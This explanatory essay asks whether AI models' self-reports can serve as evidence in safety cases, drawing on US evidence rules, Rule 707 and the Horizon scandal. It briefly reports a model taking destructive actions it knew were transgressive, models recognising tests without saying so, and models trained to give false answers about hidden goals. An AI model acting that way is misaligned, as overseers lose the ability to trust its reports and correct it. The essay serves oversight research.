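# Should an AI model's self-reports be treated as testimony or as automatic records?

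## What does it mean for evidence to need a sponsor, or to authenticate itself?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings. AI developers began using safety cases around 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

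*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope fixes which system the argument covers and under what conditions. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The arguments explain why the objectives hold, and the evidence (test results, expert judgements, documents) supports the arguments. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and an overseer, such as a board or a regulator, uses it to make the decision. The overseer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer provides convincing reasons to think otherwise.

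Reviewers do find weaknesses in developers' safety arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge of it. The reviewers raised new concerns serious enough to affect what the argument covered and how far it could be relied on for decisions. Anthropic submitted one of its risk reports to an internal stress-testing team and the nonprofit METR, and both endorsed the company's estimate of the risk but doubted parts of the evidence and argument behind it.

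The evidence gets harder to supply as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to argue that a model cannot do the damage, since it failed the dangerous tasks. Once a model passes those tests, the developer needs another argument, perhaps that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm or that it reliably would not try. To support the claim that it would not try, the developer may turn to three kinds of evidence from the model itself.

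- **Self-report:** a model's statement about its own states, reasons, knowledge or past conduct. Anthropic ran automated interviews with its model Claude Mythos Preview about the model's circumstances, as part of an assessment of its welfare. An auditor who asks a model whether it has ever hidden a mistake collects evidence of the same kind.
- **Chain of thought:** the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Halfway through a coding task, for example, a model might write that the task looks like a test.
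- **Interpretability output:** a reading or description that researchers derive from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) or from its weights (the numbers that training fixed). Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

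The same Anthropic assessment shows why a developer would want more than one of these. Mythos 5 often registered that it was being tested or graded, but its written text did not always mention this.

### Foundation, sponsors and hearsay

American federal courts have detailed rules for what must support an item of evidence before anyone may rely on it. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains the current text, which dates from 1975 and includes amendments up to December 2024. The rules bind only federal courts, and most don't apply to grand juries, sentencing or bail. No review board has to follow them when it reads a safety case. They are still worth borrowing from, because lawyers have spent fifty years applying them to phone logs, screenshots and hard drives, and have had to separate questions that are easy to confuse.

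The party that offers an item as evidence is its proponent. Before a jury sees a photograph of a road junction, the proponent has to show that the photograph is of that junction, usually by calling somebody who knows the place. What the proponent must show first is called the foundation. The person who vouches for the item and answers questions about it is the sponsor, or in court, the sponsoring witness.

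Because a photograph can't answer questions, a sponsor answers them for it. Rule 602 limits ordinary witnesses to matters they know about personally, Rule 603 puts them under oath, and the other side's lawyer can then cross-examine them. If the photograph shows a junction, the lawyer might ask how often the sponsor drives through it, or whether the stop sign was there in March.

The rule against hearsay comes from the same concern. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, gives the example of a text message on a phone in which the sender writes that Tammy saw Dan shoot a bank guard. If prosecutors offer the message to prove that Dan fired the gun, it is hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that what it says is true. Tammy is not at the hearing, so nobody can ask her how good the light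 was or whether she had a grudge against Dan. Courts exclude hearsay unless one of many exceptions applies, such as the one for routine business records. Only a person's assertions can be hearsay, so the timestamp that the phone automatically added to the message is not hearsay.

Evidence that satisfies these rules is admissible, which means only that the judge or jury may consider it. Its weight is how much it counts. Rule 401 sets a very low bar for relevance, requiring only that evidence have "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. Rule 104(e) leaves each party free to attack the weight or credibility of admitted evidence, and jurors may disbelieve all of a witness's testimony.

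### Two standards of proof

Somebody has to decide whether a foundation is good enough, and Rule 104 contains two ways of doing it.

Under Rule 104(a), the judge personally decides questions such as whether a witness is qualified or a privilege applies. The judge has to find the answer more likely than not, and may consider almost any material, including material the jury could never see.

Rule 104(b) governs items that are relevant only if some further fact is true. For example, a threatening letter matters in a trial only if the defendant wrote it. The proponent needs proof "sufficient to support a finding" of that fact, and the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could make the finding. *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), which Justia reproduces, concerned evidence of a defendant's other bad acts. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge need not first find that the acts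 probably happened. The rule's drafters explained in a note, which appears in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), that letting judges alone decide such questions would greatly restrict the jury's job and in some cases virtually destroy it.

The two standards can give opposite results on the same proof. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the defendant wrote the letter. The judge would exclude the letter under 104(a), but would let the jury consider it under 104(b) if reasonable jurors could conclude from the same proof that the defendant probably wrote it.

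Authentication, which means showing that an item is what its proponent says it is, only has to meet the lower standard. That is tolerable in court because the jury considers the question again after the judge. An AI company's review board usually has no equivalent of the jury. If the board accepts a transcript because it could be genuine, and then treats it as genuine, it skips the second review that made the low standard safe.

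### Rule 901: showing what an item is

Under the general requirement in Rule 901(a), the proponent must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item "is what the proponent claims it is." The more the proponent claims, the more evidence is needed. It takes little evidence to show that a printout came from a certain laptop, but more to show that a particular person typed the words on it.

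Rule 901(b) lists ten examples of how to authenticate evidence. The simplest, 901(b)(1), is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as the local who recognises the junction. Rule 901(b)(9), written with machines in mind, allows evidence that describes a process or system and shows "that it produces an accurate result." The drafters' notes, in Justia's *Title 28, Appendix—Rules of Evidence*, give X-rays as the familiar case and computers as the newer one. Nobody can look through the skin at a broken rib to compare it with the film, so the proponent explains how X-ray machines work and why their pictures are accurate.

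In practice, a person usually still vouches for the evidence. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, collected the federal opinions since 2020 that deal with authentication under 901(b)(9), the process rule, and found nineteen. Nearly all concerned computers, phones, GPS units or similar devices. The proponent had relied on the process rule in only two, while thirteen opinions mentioned the witness with knowledge as a companion or alternative to it. The sample excludes cases without a written opinion, which probably include most of the easy ones. Still, it suggests that a lawyer who wants a screenshot admitted will look first for a person who can say where it came from.

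### Rule 902: evidence that authenticates itself

Under Rule 902, some items are self-authenticating, meaning they need no outside proof that they are genuine. They include government documents bearing a seal, newspapers, official publications and trade labels. A court can admit a wrapper marked Baby Ruth, for example, without a witness from the candy company. The drafters thought calling a witness would waste time, because people are very unlikely to forge a newspaper, and forging a government seal is risky and easy to detect. The other side can still argue that the item is fake.

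Electronic records were added to the list of self-authenticating evidence in December 2017, mostly to save money. At the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, prosecutors wanted to use a saved copy of a WikiLeaks page from the Wayback Machine, an internet archive in San Francisco. The judge would admit it if the archive's records custodian travelled to Maryland to authenticate it in person. The committee that drafts the rules had noticed that parties often went to this sort of expense, and then the opponent conceded that the record was authentic or asked the witness no questions.

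Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generates. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* describes a dispute over whether someone plugged a certain USB drive into a home computer. Windows logs such connections automatically, and a technician in Boston has printed the entry. Under the old practice, the technician would have traveled to the trial in Chicago to explain the log and the printout. Under 902(13), the technician instead signs a certificate stating that Windows regularly records these connections, that the recording process produces accurate results, and that the printout matches what the computer held.

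A record that supposedly authenticates itself under 902(13) still has a sponsor, the "qualified person" who signs a certificate that the record came from a system "that produces an accurate result." The proponent must give the other side reasonable written notice before the trial and make both the record and the certificate available for inspection. The committee added in its note, which Justia also prints, that a certificate fails if the same words from a live witness would have failed. If the opponent disputes the process, the technician may have to travel to Chicago after all.

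Rule 902(14) does the same for copies. Forensic examiners rarely work on an original phone or hard drive, since opening files can change them, so they copy the contents and examine the copy. To show that the two match, they compare hash values, which are strings of characters that an algorithm calculates from the entire contents of a file or drive. The copy is not identical if the values differ, and a difference anywhere in the contents is highly improbable if they agree. A qualified person certifies that they made the comparison, again with notice to the other side.

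"Needs a sponsor" and "authenticates itself" turn out to be the two ends of a range, with most machine evidence somewhere in between:

| Item | What the proponent supplies | Whom the other side can question |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, product label | The item | Nobody |
| Copy of a hard drive, 902(14) | Certificate that the copy matches, plus notice | The certifier, if the copy is in dispute |
| Automatic log, 902(13) | Certificate that the system produces accurate results, plus notice | The certifier, if the process is in dispute |
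| Photograph, 901(b)(1) | A witness who knows what it shows | That witness, about the photograph |
| An eyewitness's account | The eyewitness, under oath | The eyewitness, about the event itself |

### Genuine and wrong

Every row but the last deals with authenticity, meaning whether an item is what its proponent says it is. Authenticity differs from reliability, which is whether the process that produced the item tends to give true results on the point at issue.

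A thermometer log shows how authenticity differs from reliability. Suppose a clinic stores vaccines in a refrigerator, where a sensor records the temperature every ten minutes. After a batch spoils, the clinic produces a log showing a steady 4°C all week. Its hash matches the one the clinic's system stored on the day, so nobody has edited the file. But the sensor reads three degrees low, and the refrigerator was at 7°C. The log is authentic but wrong, and the hash can't reveal the error. Now suppose a freshly calibrated sensor produces an accurate log, but a clerk hands over the file from the refrigerator next door. The process is reliable, but the file isn't what the clinic says it is, and calibrating the sensor wouldn't reveal the mix-up.

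The record could also be a model transcript instead of a log. An auditor asks a model whether it changed any files outside its assigned folder, and the model answers that it did not. The developer saves the conversation and computes a hash. Six months later, a regulator receives a copy and finds that the hash matches, so the regulator can be confident that nobody has altered the text since the developer computed the hash. But the match is no evidence of whether the model changed the files, because the hash would match even if the model's answer was false.

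A matching hash establishes only part of authenticity. The developer claims that this is the unaltered output of a particular model version, but the hash supports only the claim that it is unaltered, and only since someone computed the hash. Other evidence has to establish which version was running and under what instructions. Courts face the same problem with chat logs. In *United States v. Browne*, a 2016 case that the *Judicature* article discusses, Facebook's records could confirm which accounts had exchanged messages and when, but linking the defendant to the "Billy Button" account required other evidence: his admission to the police, his victims' identification of him, and a phone found at his home.

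A developer might also hand over one transcript out of fifty, and that selection could be misleading even if every transcript is genuine. Rule 106 addresses a version of this problem by letting the opposing party require the introduction of any other part of a statement, or any related statement, that in fairness should be considered with it. An overseer who wants that protection has to ask for the other forty-nine transcripts.

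Authenticity and reliability are most easily confused in the phrase "accurate result", which appears in both 901(b)(9) and 902(13). For the refrigerator, the result is plainly the temperature. For a language model, it could be either the text the model produced or the fact that the text asserts. If it is the text, any competent logging system is accurate, and an engineer could honestly sign the certificate. If it is the fact, the engineer would have to certify that the model gives true answers about its own conduct, which is a far larger claim. A certificate of the first kind can easily be mistaken for one of the second. The committee's note to 902(13) points to the first reading. It says that authenticating a computer's output "establishes only that the output came from the computer", and that the opponent may still object that the information is unreliable.

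Judges have not always kept to that line. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a federal court in Mississippi that refused to treat a UPS truck's movement data as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. The court was following the rule's wording, which is the problem. The drafting committee has conceded that 901(b)(9) is "an odd fit for an authenticity rule", since it makes accuracy part of authentication, which has only the lower standard of proof to meet. Scientific methods must usually pass the stricter test for expert witnesses in Rule 702. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply much the same test to AI output that a party offers without an expert, though Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says it is more than three years from taking effect.

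How much of this an overseer needs depends on what the transcript is meant to prove. An out-of-court statement is hearsay only when a party offers it to prove that what it says is true, and the same test is useful for safety cases. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses requests for help with nerve agents, and submits a thousand transcripts of the model refusing. The refusals are themselves the behaviour the developer is claiming, so the overseer doesn't need to decide whether the model's words are true. Once the overseer knows that the transcripts are genuine, complete and from the right model, the remaining question is whether the thousand test prompts resemble what real users will type. But if the developer submits a transcript in which the model says it has no hidden goals, the developer is offering that statement for its truth. Even a perfect record of the conversation would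 show only that the model said it, and the overseer would still have to find out whether it is true.

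## What happened when courts accepted computer output with nobody to vouch for it?

From the mid-1980s, English criminal courts refused computer output unless somebody vouched for the computer. Since 2000 they have presumed that the computer was working, and left it to the other side to find evidence that it was not.

### England drops the certificate

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who offered a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document. A certificate from someone responsible for running the computer could satisfy both requirements.

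The courts did not expect the person vouching for a computer to know much about it. *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case, went to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. A store detective had checked the rolls from the tills, which were linked to a central computer, and found no sale that matched the goods. She was not a computer expert, but she knew how the tills worked and testified that there had been no trouble with the computer. The Lords accepted this, and Lord Griffiths thought that parties would very rarely need an expert to give such evidence.

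In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends reforms to English law, advised Parliament to repeal section 69 and put nothing in its place. It thought most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from people entering wrong data, which a certificate about the machine would not catch. It also argued that computers were becoming so complicated that few people could honestly certify the whole system, and that a party holding a printout from someone else's computer might be unable to get a certificate.

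The repeal took effect in April 2000, and an older common-law presumption applied instead. Without evidence to the contrary, a court assumes that a mechanical instrument was working properly at the relevant time. Judges had applied this presumption to speedometers and traffic lights, and now they applied it to computers. In theory, a defendant could easily displace it by producing some evidence of a fault. The prosecution then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer had worked properly.

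That is a fair arrangement for a traffic light. If the light sticks on red, everyone at the junction notices, and a driver can call another driver to testify. But a fault in a large accounting system may affect one branch on one evening, and the person at the counter may see nothing unusual.

### Horizon

The Post Office was installing such a system, called Horizon, around the time section 69 was repealed. Its supplier was ICL, later renamed Fujitsu after its owner. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered each transaction on a terminal, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, either money had gone missing or the figure was wrong. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that rested on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought about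 700 of those prosecutions itself.

To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu held that evidence. Its engineers kept a log of known errors and an audit trail of transactions, while the subpostmaster saw only the branch terminal and its printouts. If defence lawyers asked for Fujitsu's records, the Post Office could reply that they had not identified a specific fault that would make the records relevant. The lawyers could hardly identify one before seeing the records. Subpostmasters who rang the helpline often heard that nobody else was having this problem.

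Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, was able to challenge Horizon more than most defendants. She had an expert witness, Charles McLachlan, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for Fujitsu's data. They did not get most of it, so McLachlan could only describe ways Horizon might have gone wrong. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. In October 2010 the jury convicted Misra of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault that was causing discrepancies in branch accounts. Nobody told Misra's lawyers about it, although a note of the discussion included a warning that the fault could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

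In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser decided a civil claim by about 550 subpostmasters. He found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

The presumption was one cause among several. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and if the Post Office had obeyed it, the error log would have been enough to displace the presumption in many cases. The Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it, concluded that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert witness by failing to disclose bugs he knew about. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a theft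 charge, so no court tested the figures used against them.

Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters even if it had stayed in force. Long after its repeal, Fujitsu staff still used its wording in their witness statements, declaring that to the best of their knowledge the system had been operating properly at all material times. One employee included the same declaration in a statement for the 2019 trial, and Fraser found that it was standard company wording. The Post Office could probably have found people to sign section 69 certificates easily. A certificate would have helped only if the defence had the error log and could question the person who signed.

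In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed that any change apply only to evidence that software generates, and not to material that a device merely captures or records, such as photographs and messages between people. The House of Lords debated the presumption in March 2026.

### The witness who pressed the button

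American federal courts, by contrast, require the party offering computer output to supply a foundation for it. Even so, AI output can reach a jury without testimony from anyone who understands it. An expert who relies on an AI tool has to satisfy Rule 702, the reliability test for expert witnesses. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply if the party calls no expert and instead offers the output with a certificate under Rule 902(13) or through an ordinary witness.

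Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match that comes in through somebody who only "pressed the button" and could not explain how the software found it. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has a starker one. In an abstract that Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. (Bellin would close the gap with the hearsay rule.)

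Much computer output needs no expert, but it is hard to say which output does. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool police use to copy the contents of phones. A straight copy may not need an expert. But if someone feeds the copy into an AI tool that infers who the owner was working with, the result is the kind of conclusion an expert would normally reach. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the same meeting that a judge could now admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without scrutiny under Rule 702.

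### Why the process rule does not fill the gap

Rule 901(b)(9), the process rule, requires proof of accuracy, but that proof has to meet only the low standard for authenticity. Edward Imwinkelried, another law professor, has argued that the rule doesn't belong among the authentication rules and that the committee should repeal it.

The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who prepares its drafts, was wary of repeal because it might cause trouble for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the study behind the figures in the previous section, tests that concern. None of its nineteen federal opinions, which date from January 2020 to April 2026, involved a scale or a blood pressure machine. In seventeen of them the proponent had not relied on the rule, and in ten of those the court still found the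 evidence admissible or potentially admissible. The sample is small, but it gives little sign that litigants need the rule.

Several of the opinions confused authenticity with reliability. A court in Louisiana, ruling on Google Earth screenshots of a roof, relied on an appeals court's earlier statement that the proponent would have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy". Showing that a screenshot came from Google Earth should be enough to authenticate it. A New York court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages across the board, partly because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their reliability. In a case about missing mail, a federal appeals court considered whether a witness had shown that an Apple AirTag was accurate, although the objection was about authentication.

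The confusion can lead a court to keep out a genuine screenshot because nobody has proved that the map is right. The more dangerous mistake for AI output is that a court may decide a complicated system is accurate on proof that only had to be good enough for a reasonable jury, and never return to the question.

Courts also mix up the two standards of proof elsewhere. Furman explains that some courts had been applying the weaker standard in Rule 104(b) to questions the judge should have decided under Rule 104(a). In May 2026 the committee voted to seek public comment on an amendment that would add "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, to the text of Rule 104(a).

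### Rule 707, first attempt

The committee chose to fill the gap with a new rule rather than amend Rule 702, which had changed as recently as 2023 and applies to experts of every kind. It published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would have applied to a witness saying the same thing, the court could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The new rule would not apply to "simple scientific instruments".

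Fifty-nine written comments arrived by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) puts the eventual total at more than 70.

Some critics faulted the drafting because "machine-generated" could cover a fax or an email and nobody could say which instruments counted as simple. Others objected to the design. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) called for standards written for machines, so that each reader would not have to translate terms meant for human experts. Capra objected that AI evidence would then face one set of standards when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a past chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section rejected the premise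 that AI output resembles testimony.

The Justice Department wanted no new rule. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's summary, the department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative need. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that trial lawyers warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value. Owens said that federal defenders were now seeing such evidence in their cases. The department prosecutes cases and the defenders represent the accused, so neither is neutral about how common the problem is. But the department's position has a weakness however common the problem is, because if Rule 702 applies only when somebody testifies as an expert, a party can avoid it by not calling one.

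### Should there have to be an expert?

The committee spent most of its redrafting effort on whether a party had to produce an expert to show that the output was reliable, which the published draft did not say. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, applauded the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other commenters feared that it gave parties a recognised way to do without an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* takes the more hopeful view that the rule would stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards for human experts.

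The argument for requiring an expert is that an AI system's mistakes are usually hidden. For example, a facial recognition system may do badly on faces unlike those in its training data. The technician who ran the search can't say whether that happened, and the opposing party may not know to ask. An expert can at least answer questions about the training data and the tests.

Some commenters, however, called an expert-only rule unnecessarily strict. If independent researchers have tested a system on thousands of cases with known answers and it was nearly always right, a judge may learn more from their results than from an expert's explanation of how the system works. A few commenters went further and suggested that AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make a rule requiring experts outdated.

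"Self-validating" could mean that a system comes with tests anyone can rerun against answers obtained another way. That would be ordinary validation made convenient, and people would still have to choose the tests and check that they suited the case. It could also mean that the system assesses its own output and reports that the output is sound. A judge would then need a reason from outside the system to trust that assessment, just as the clinic's refrigerator sensor would still have needed checking if it had printed "calibrated" beside each reading.

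Capra gave the committee three versions of Rule 707. The first required an expert to establish reliability. The second, which members preferred, usually required an expert but let the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The third also required an expert to appear at trial for cross-examination, which would have left little difference between Rule 707 and Rule 702.

| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
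|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated evidence" without an expert | Products of "artificial intelligence" without an expert |
| Leaves out | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court may accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |
| Test | A cross-reference to Rule 702 | The same requirements, written out |
| Expert foundation | Silent | Ordinarily required; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
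| Notice to the other side | Only in the committee's note | In the rule itself |

To pass the test, the party offering the evidence must show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, is the product of reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Under the draft note, a judge should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances close enough to the case at hand, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. The judge should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system and whether the opponent can get access to it. A trial in 2010 would have gone very differently if the defence lawyer had had answers to those questions.

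According to the note, a certificate under Rule 902(13) is not enough because it covers only authenticity. The note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low error rate as other proof, but says a proponent will ordinarily be unable to meet the standards without an expert.

The note also deals with systems that nobody can explain. It attributes the problem to machines that have learned to program themselves, which is an odd description, since ordinary training already leaves large neural networks very hard to explain. Under the note, a court should usually find that the proponent of such a system's output has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent can still do so through an expert who describes how the developer trained the system and produces validation studies with a low error rate. The draft therefore doesn't require anyone to explain why the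 system gave a particular answer, as long as somebody can explain why its answers are usually right.

Even under the redraft, the jury might never see the expert, because the judge could hear the expert before trial, find the output reliable and admit it. The committee has worried about this for some time. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' December *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) set out language for the note on how a machine differs from a human expert at trial. The May version acknowledges that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern" and suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume output is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

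Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that campaigns on procedural rules, raised the same point in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. LCJ asked whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without a sponsoring expert to cross-examine.

### The October symposium and the second AI draft

The committee thought its changes were large enough to need another round of public comment, but in May 2026 it decided to present the draft to technologists and practising lawyers first. It would do so at a symposium during its next meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists for 15 October in Boston. The committee planned a panel of AI experts, a panel of civil and criminal litigators, and a committee discussion in the afternoon.

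The agenda also included deepfakes, meaning recordings, images or documents fabricated with AI. Like the English rule, draft Rule 901(c) would put the first burden on the challenger, who would have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is a deepfake. If the challenger did so, the party offering the item would have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic.

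Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how an opponent could ever make that first showing if deepfakes are undetectable. The subpostmasters had faced the same difficulty. Capra replied that there might be other signs, such as which device the file came from. Furman thought the first showing might be too easy, since a defendant could simply swear that he was not the person in the video. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on what evidence is enough for the first showing and whether the challenger can obtain it.

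Only fifteen of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had so far encountered a deepfake challenge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), published the day after the Boston meeting, reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta about the threat to American courts, but also notes that few cases have been reported.

No version of Rule 707 is in force, and none can take effect before December 2029. Its prospects look poor. According to Bellin's abstract, the federal proposal did not survive its public comment period, and the states have failed to agree on a solution either. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's AI rulemaking has stalled amid protests from lawyers and judges. Bloomberg Law saw some merit in the delay because it may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.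 Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province expected the text of its draft civil rules on AI evidence and deepfakes in November.

### From accounting software to frontier models

A presumption decides who loses when neither side has evidence. This is harmless when both sides could get any evidence that exists. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office benefited from the presumption and also controlled access to the records that could have defeated it, so the lack of evidence against the system was little reason to think it worked. An overseer who accepts a model's statements until somebody shows a problem is in a similar position, because the developer holds the weights, the logs and the transcripts it chose not to submit.

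Software with a good overall record can still be wrong about many of the shortfalls it reports. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software wrongly shows a shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That makes about fourteen false shortfalls a year. Suppose theft is equally rare and causes another fourteen. Investigators look only at branches with shortfalls, so half the people they investigate are innocent, even though the software gets 99.99 per cent of accounts right. Overseers of AI models also care most about rare events, such as a model concealing sabotage, and a model's reports can be accurate on average but often wrong about those events.

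Some of these problems are worse with frontier models, the most capable AI systems, than they were with Horizon. Fujitsu's engineers could recognise a bug in Horizon because they knew what the sum should have been, and a branch could in principle count its cash. There is no comparable check when a model states that it has no hidden goals. The statement could also be false without any malfunction. A model can learn in training to give untrue answers even if the computers run perfectly and the software contains no bug, so an engineer could honestly have signed a section 69 certificate for it.

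A model is easier to check than Horizon in one respect. A developer can keep a copy of the exact version and put the same question to it ten thousand times, with variations, whereas nobody could rerun a particular evening at the counter in West Byfleet. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas Horizon was no more accurate when an auditor was in the branch. Anthropic's Mythos 5 often recognised that it was being tested. This makes it harder to meet the draft note's requirement for validation in circumstances similar to the real ones.

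The other difference is that Horizon only produced figures. If an auditor asks a language model whether its answer is correct, the model will reply in the first person, perhaps with reasons, and the auditor may mistake the reply for eyewitness testimony.

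## Can a machine be a witness?

Under the American federal rules, only a person can be a witness, and the hearsay rule covers only statements made by a person. Rule 801(a) defines a statement as "a person's oral assertion, written assertion, or nonverbal conduct". If a party offers a program's output as true, the other side can't use the hearsay rule to keep it out, even if nobody can question its source.

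### A tack on a map

The word "person" mattered a great deal in the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado. Border Patrol agents arrested him on a dark night in January 2003, in a remote spot near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the United States after deportation. He testified that he had still been in Mexico, waiting for instructions from a smuggler, and that the agents must have crossed the border by accident. One agent, Garcia, had recorded their coordinates from a handheld GPS device. At trial the government produced a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack at those coordinates, clearly north of the border. The defence lawyer could ask Garcia whether she had recorded the coordinates correctly, but asking her about the tack would have been little use because she hadn't made the image. No witness explained how the tack got there.

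In *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado*, Kozinski (2015) held for a federal appeals court that the satellite image by itself, like a photograph, made no assertion. The tack on the image did assert that the coordinates were at that spot. If a person had placed and labelled it by hand, it would have been "classic hearsay", like an X labelled "hidden treasure" on a paper map. The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth and got an identical tack, which satisfied them that the program had placed the original. Because a program is not a person, the hearsay rule did not apply.

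Kozinski accepted that a machine might malfunction or give inconsistent results, but left such problems to the authentication rules, under which the government would have had to show that Google Earth was reliable. Lizarraga-Tirado had objected only on hearsay grounds, so the government never had to show this, and his conviction stood. The Louisiana court in the roof case later relied on Kozinski's passage on machine error.

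The judges' experiment showed where the tack came from, but it didn't show that the tack was in the right place. It worked because Google Earth puts the tack in the same place every time. If they had typed a question into a language model instead, they might have got a different answer from the one in the trial record.

### Which outputs depend on credibility

Roth, the Berkeley professor who addressed the rules committee in May 2026, suggests in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that modern evidence codes exempt non-persons mainly because of a fear that bloodhound evidence would become inadmissible if the dog counted as the speaker. Roth would have judges ask whether the value of the evidence depends on the machine's credibility, meaning whether it deserves to be believed.

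Roth argues that much machine output is more like a witness's account than like a physical object such as a bloodstained knife. Once somebody has shown that the knife came from the defendant's bag, jurors can judge for themselves how strong that evidence is. But when a witness describes an attack, jurors can reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the witness may be lying or mistaken.

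Some machine evidence doesn't depend on the machine's credibility. An email program that delivers the message "John ran the red light" is only a conduit, so the sender's credibility is at issue. A machine that copies a DNA sample so that an analyst can test it is a tool. And if a party offers a printout only to show that the printer had ink, the software's trustworthiness doesn't matter.

A machine's credibility matters when a party offers its output to prove that what the output conveys is true. This applies to surveillance footage, thermometer readings, breath tests and the conclusions of AI systems. Even a simple machine such as a pendulum clock qualifies if someone offers its reading to prove the time. Some cases, such as automatic transcription, are hard to classify. A tape recorder is a conduit for the speaker's words, but transcription software can make serious errors with a heavy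 accent, so its transcript may need checking as a claim about what the speaker said.

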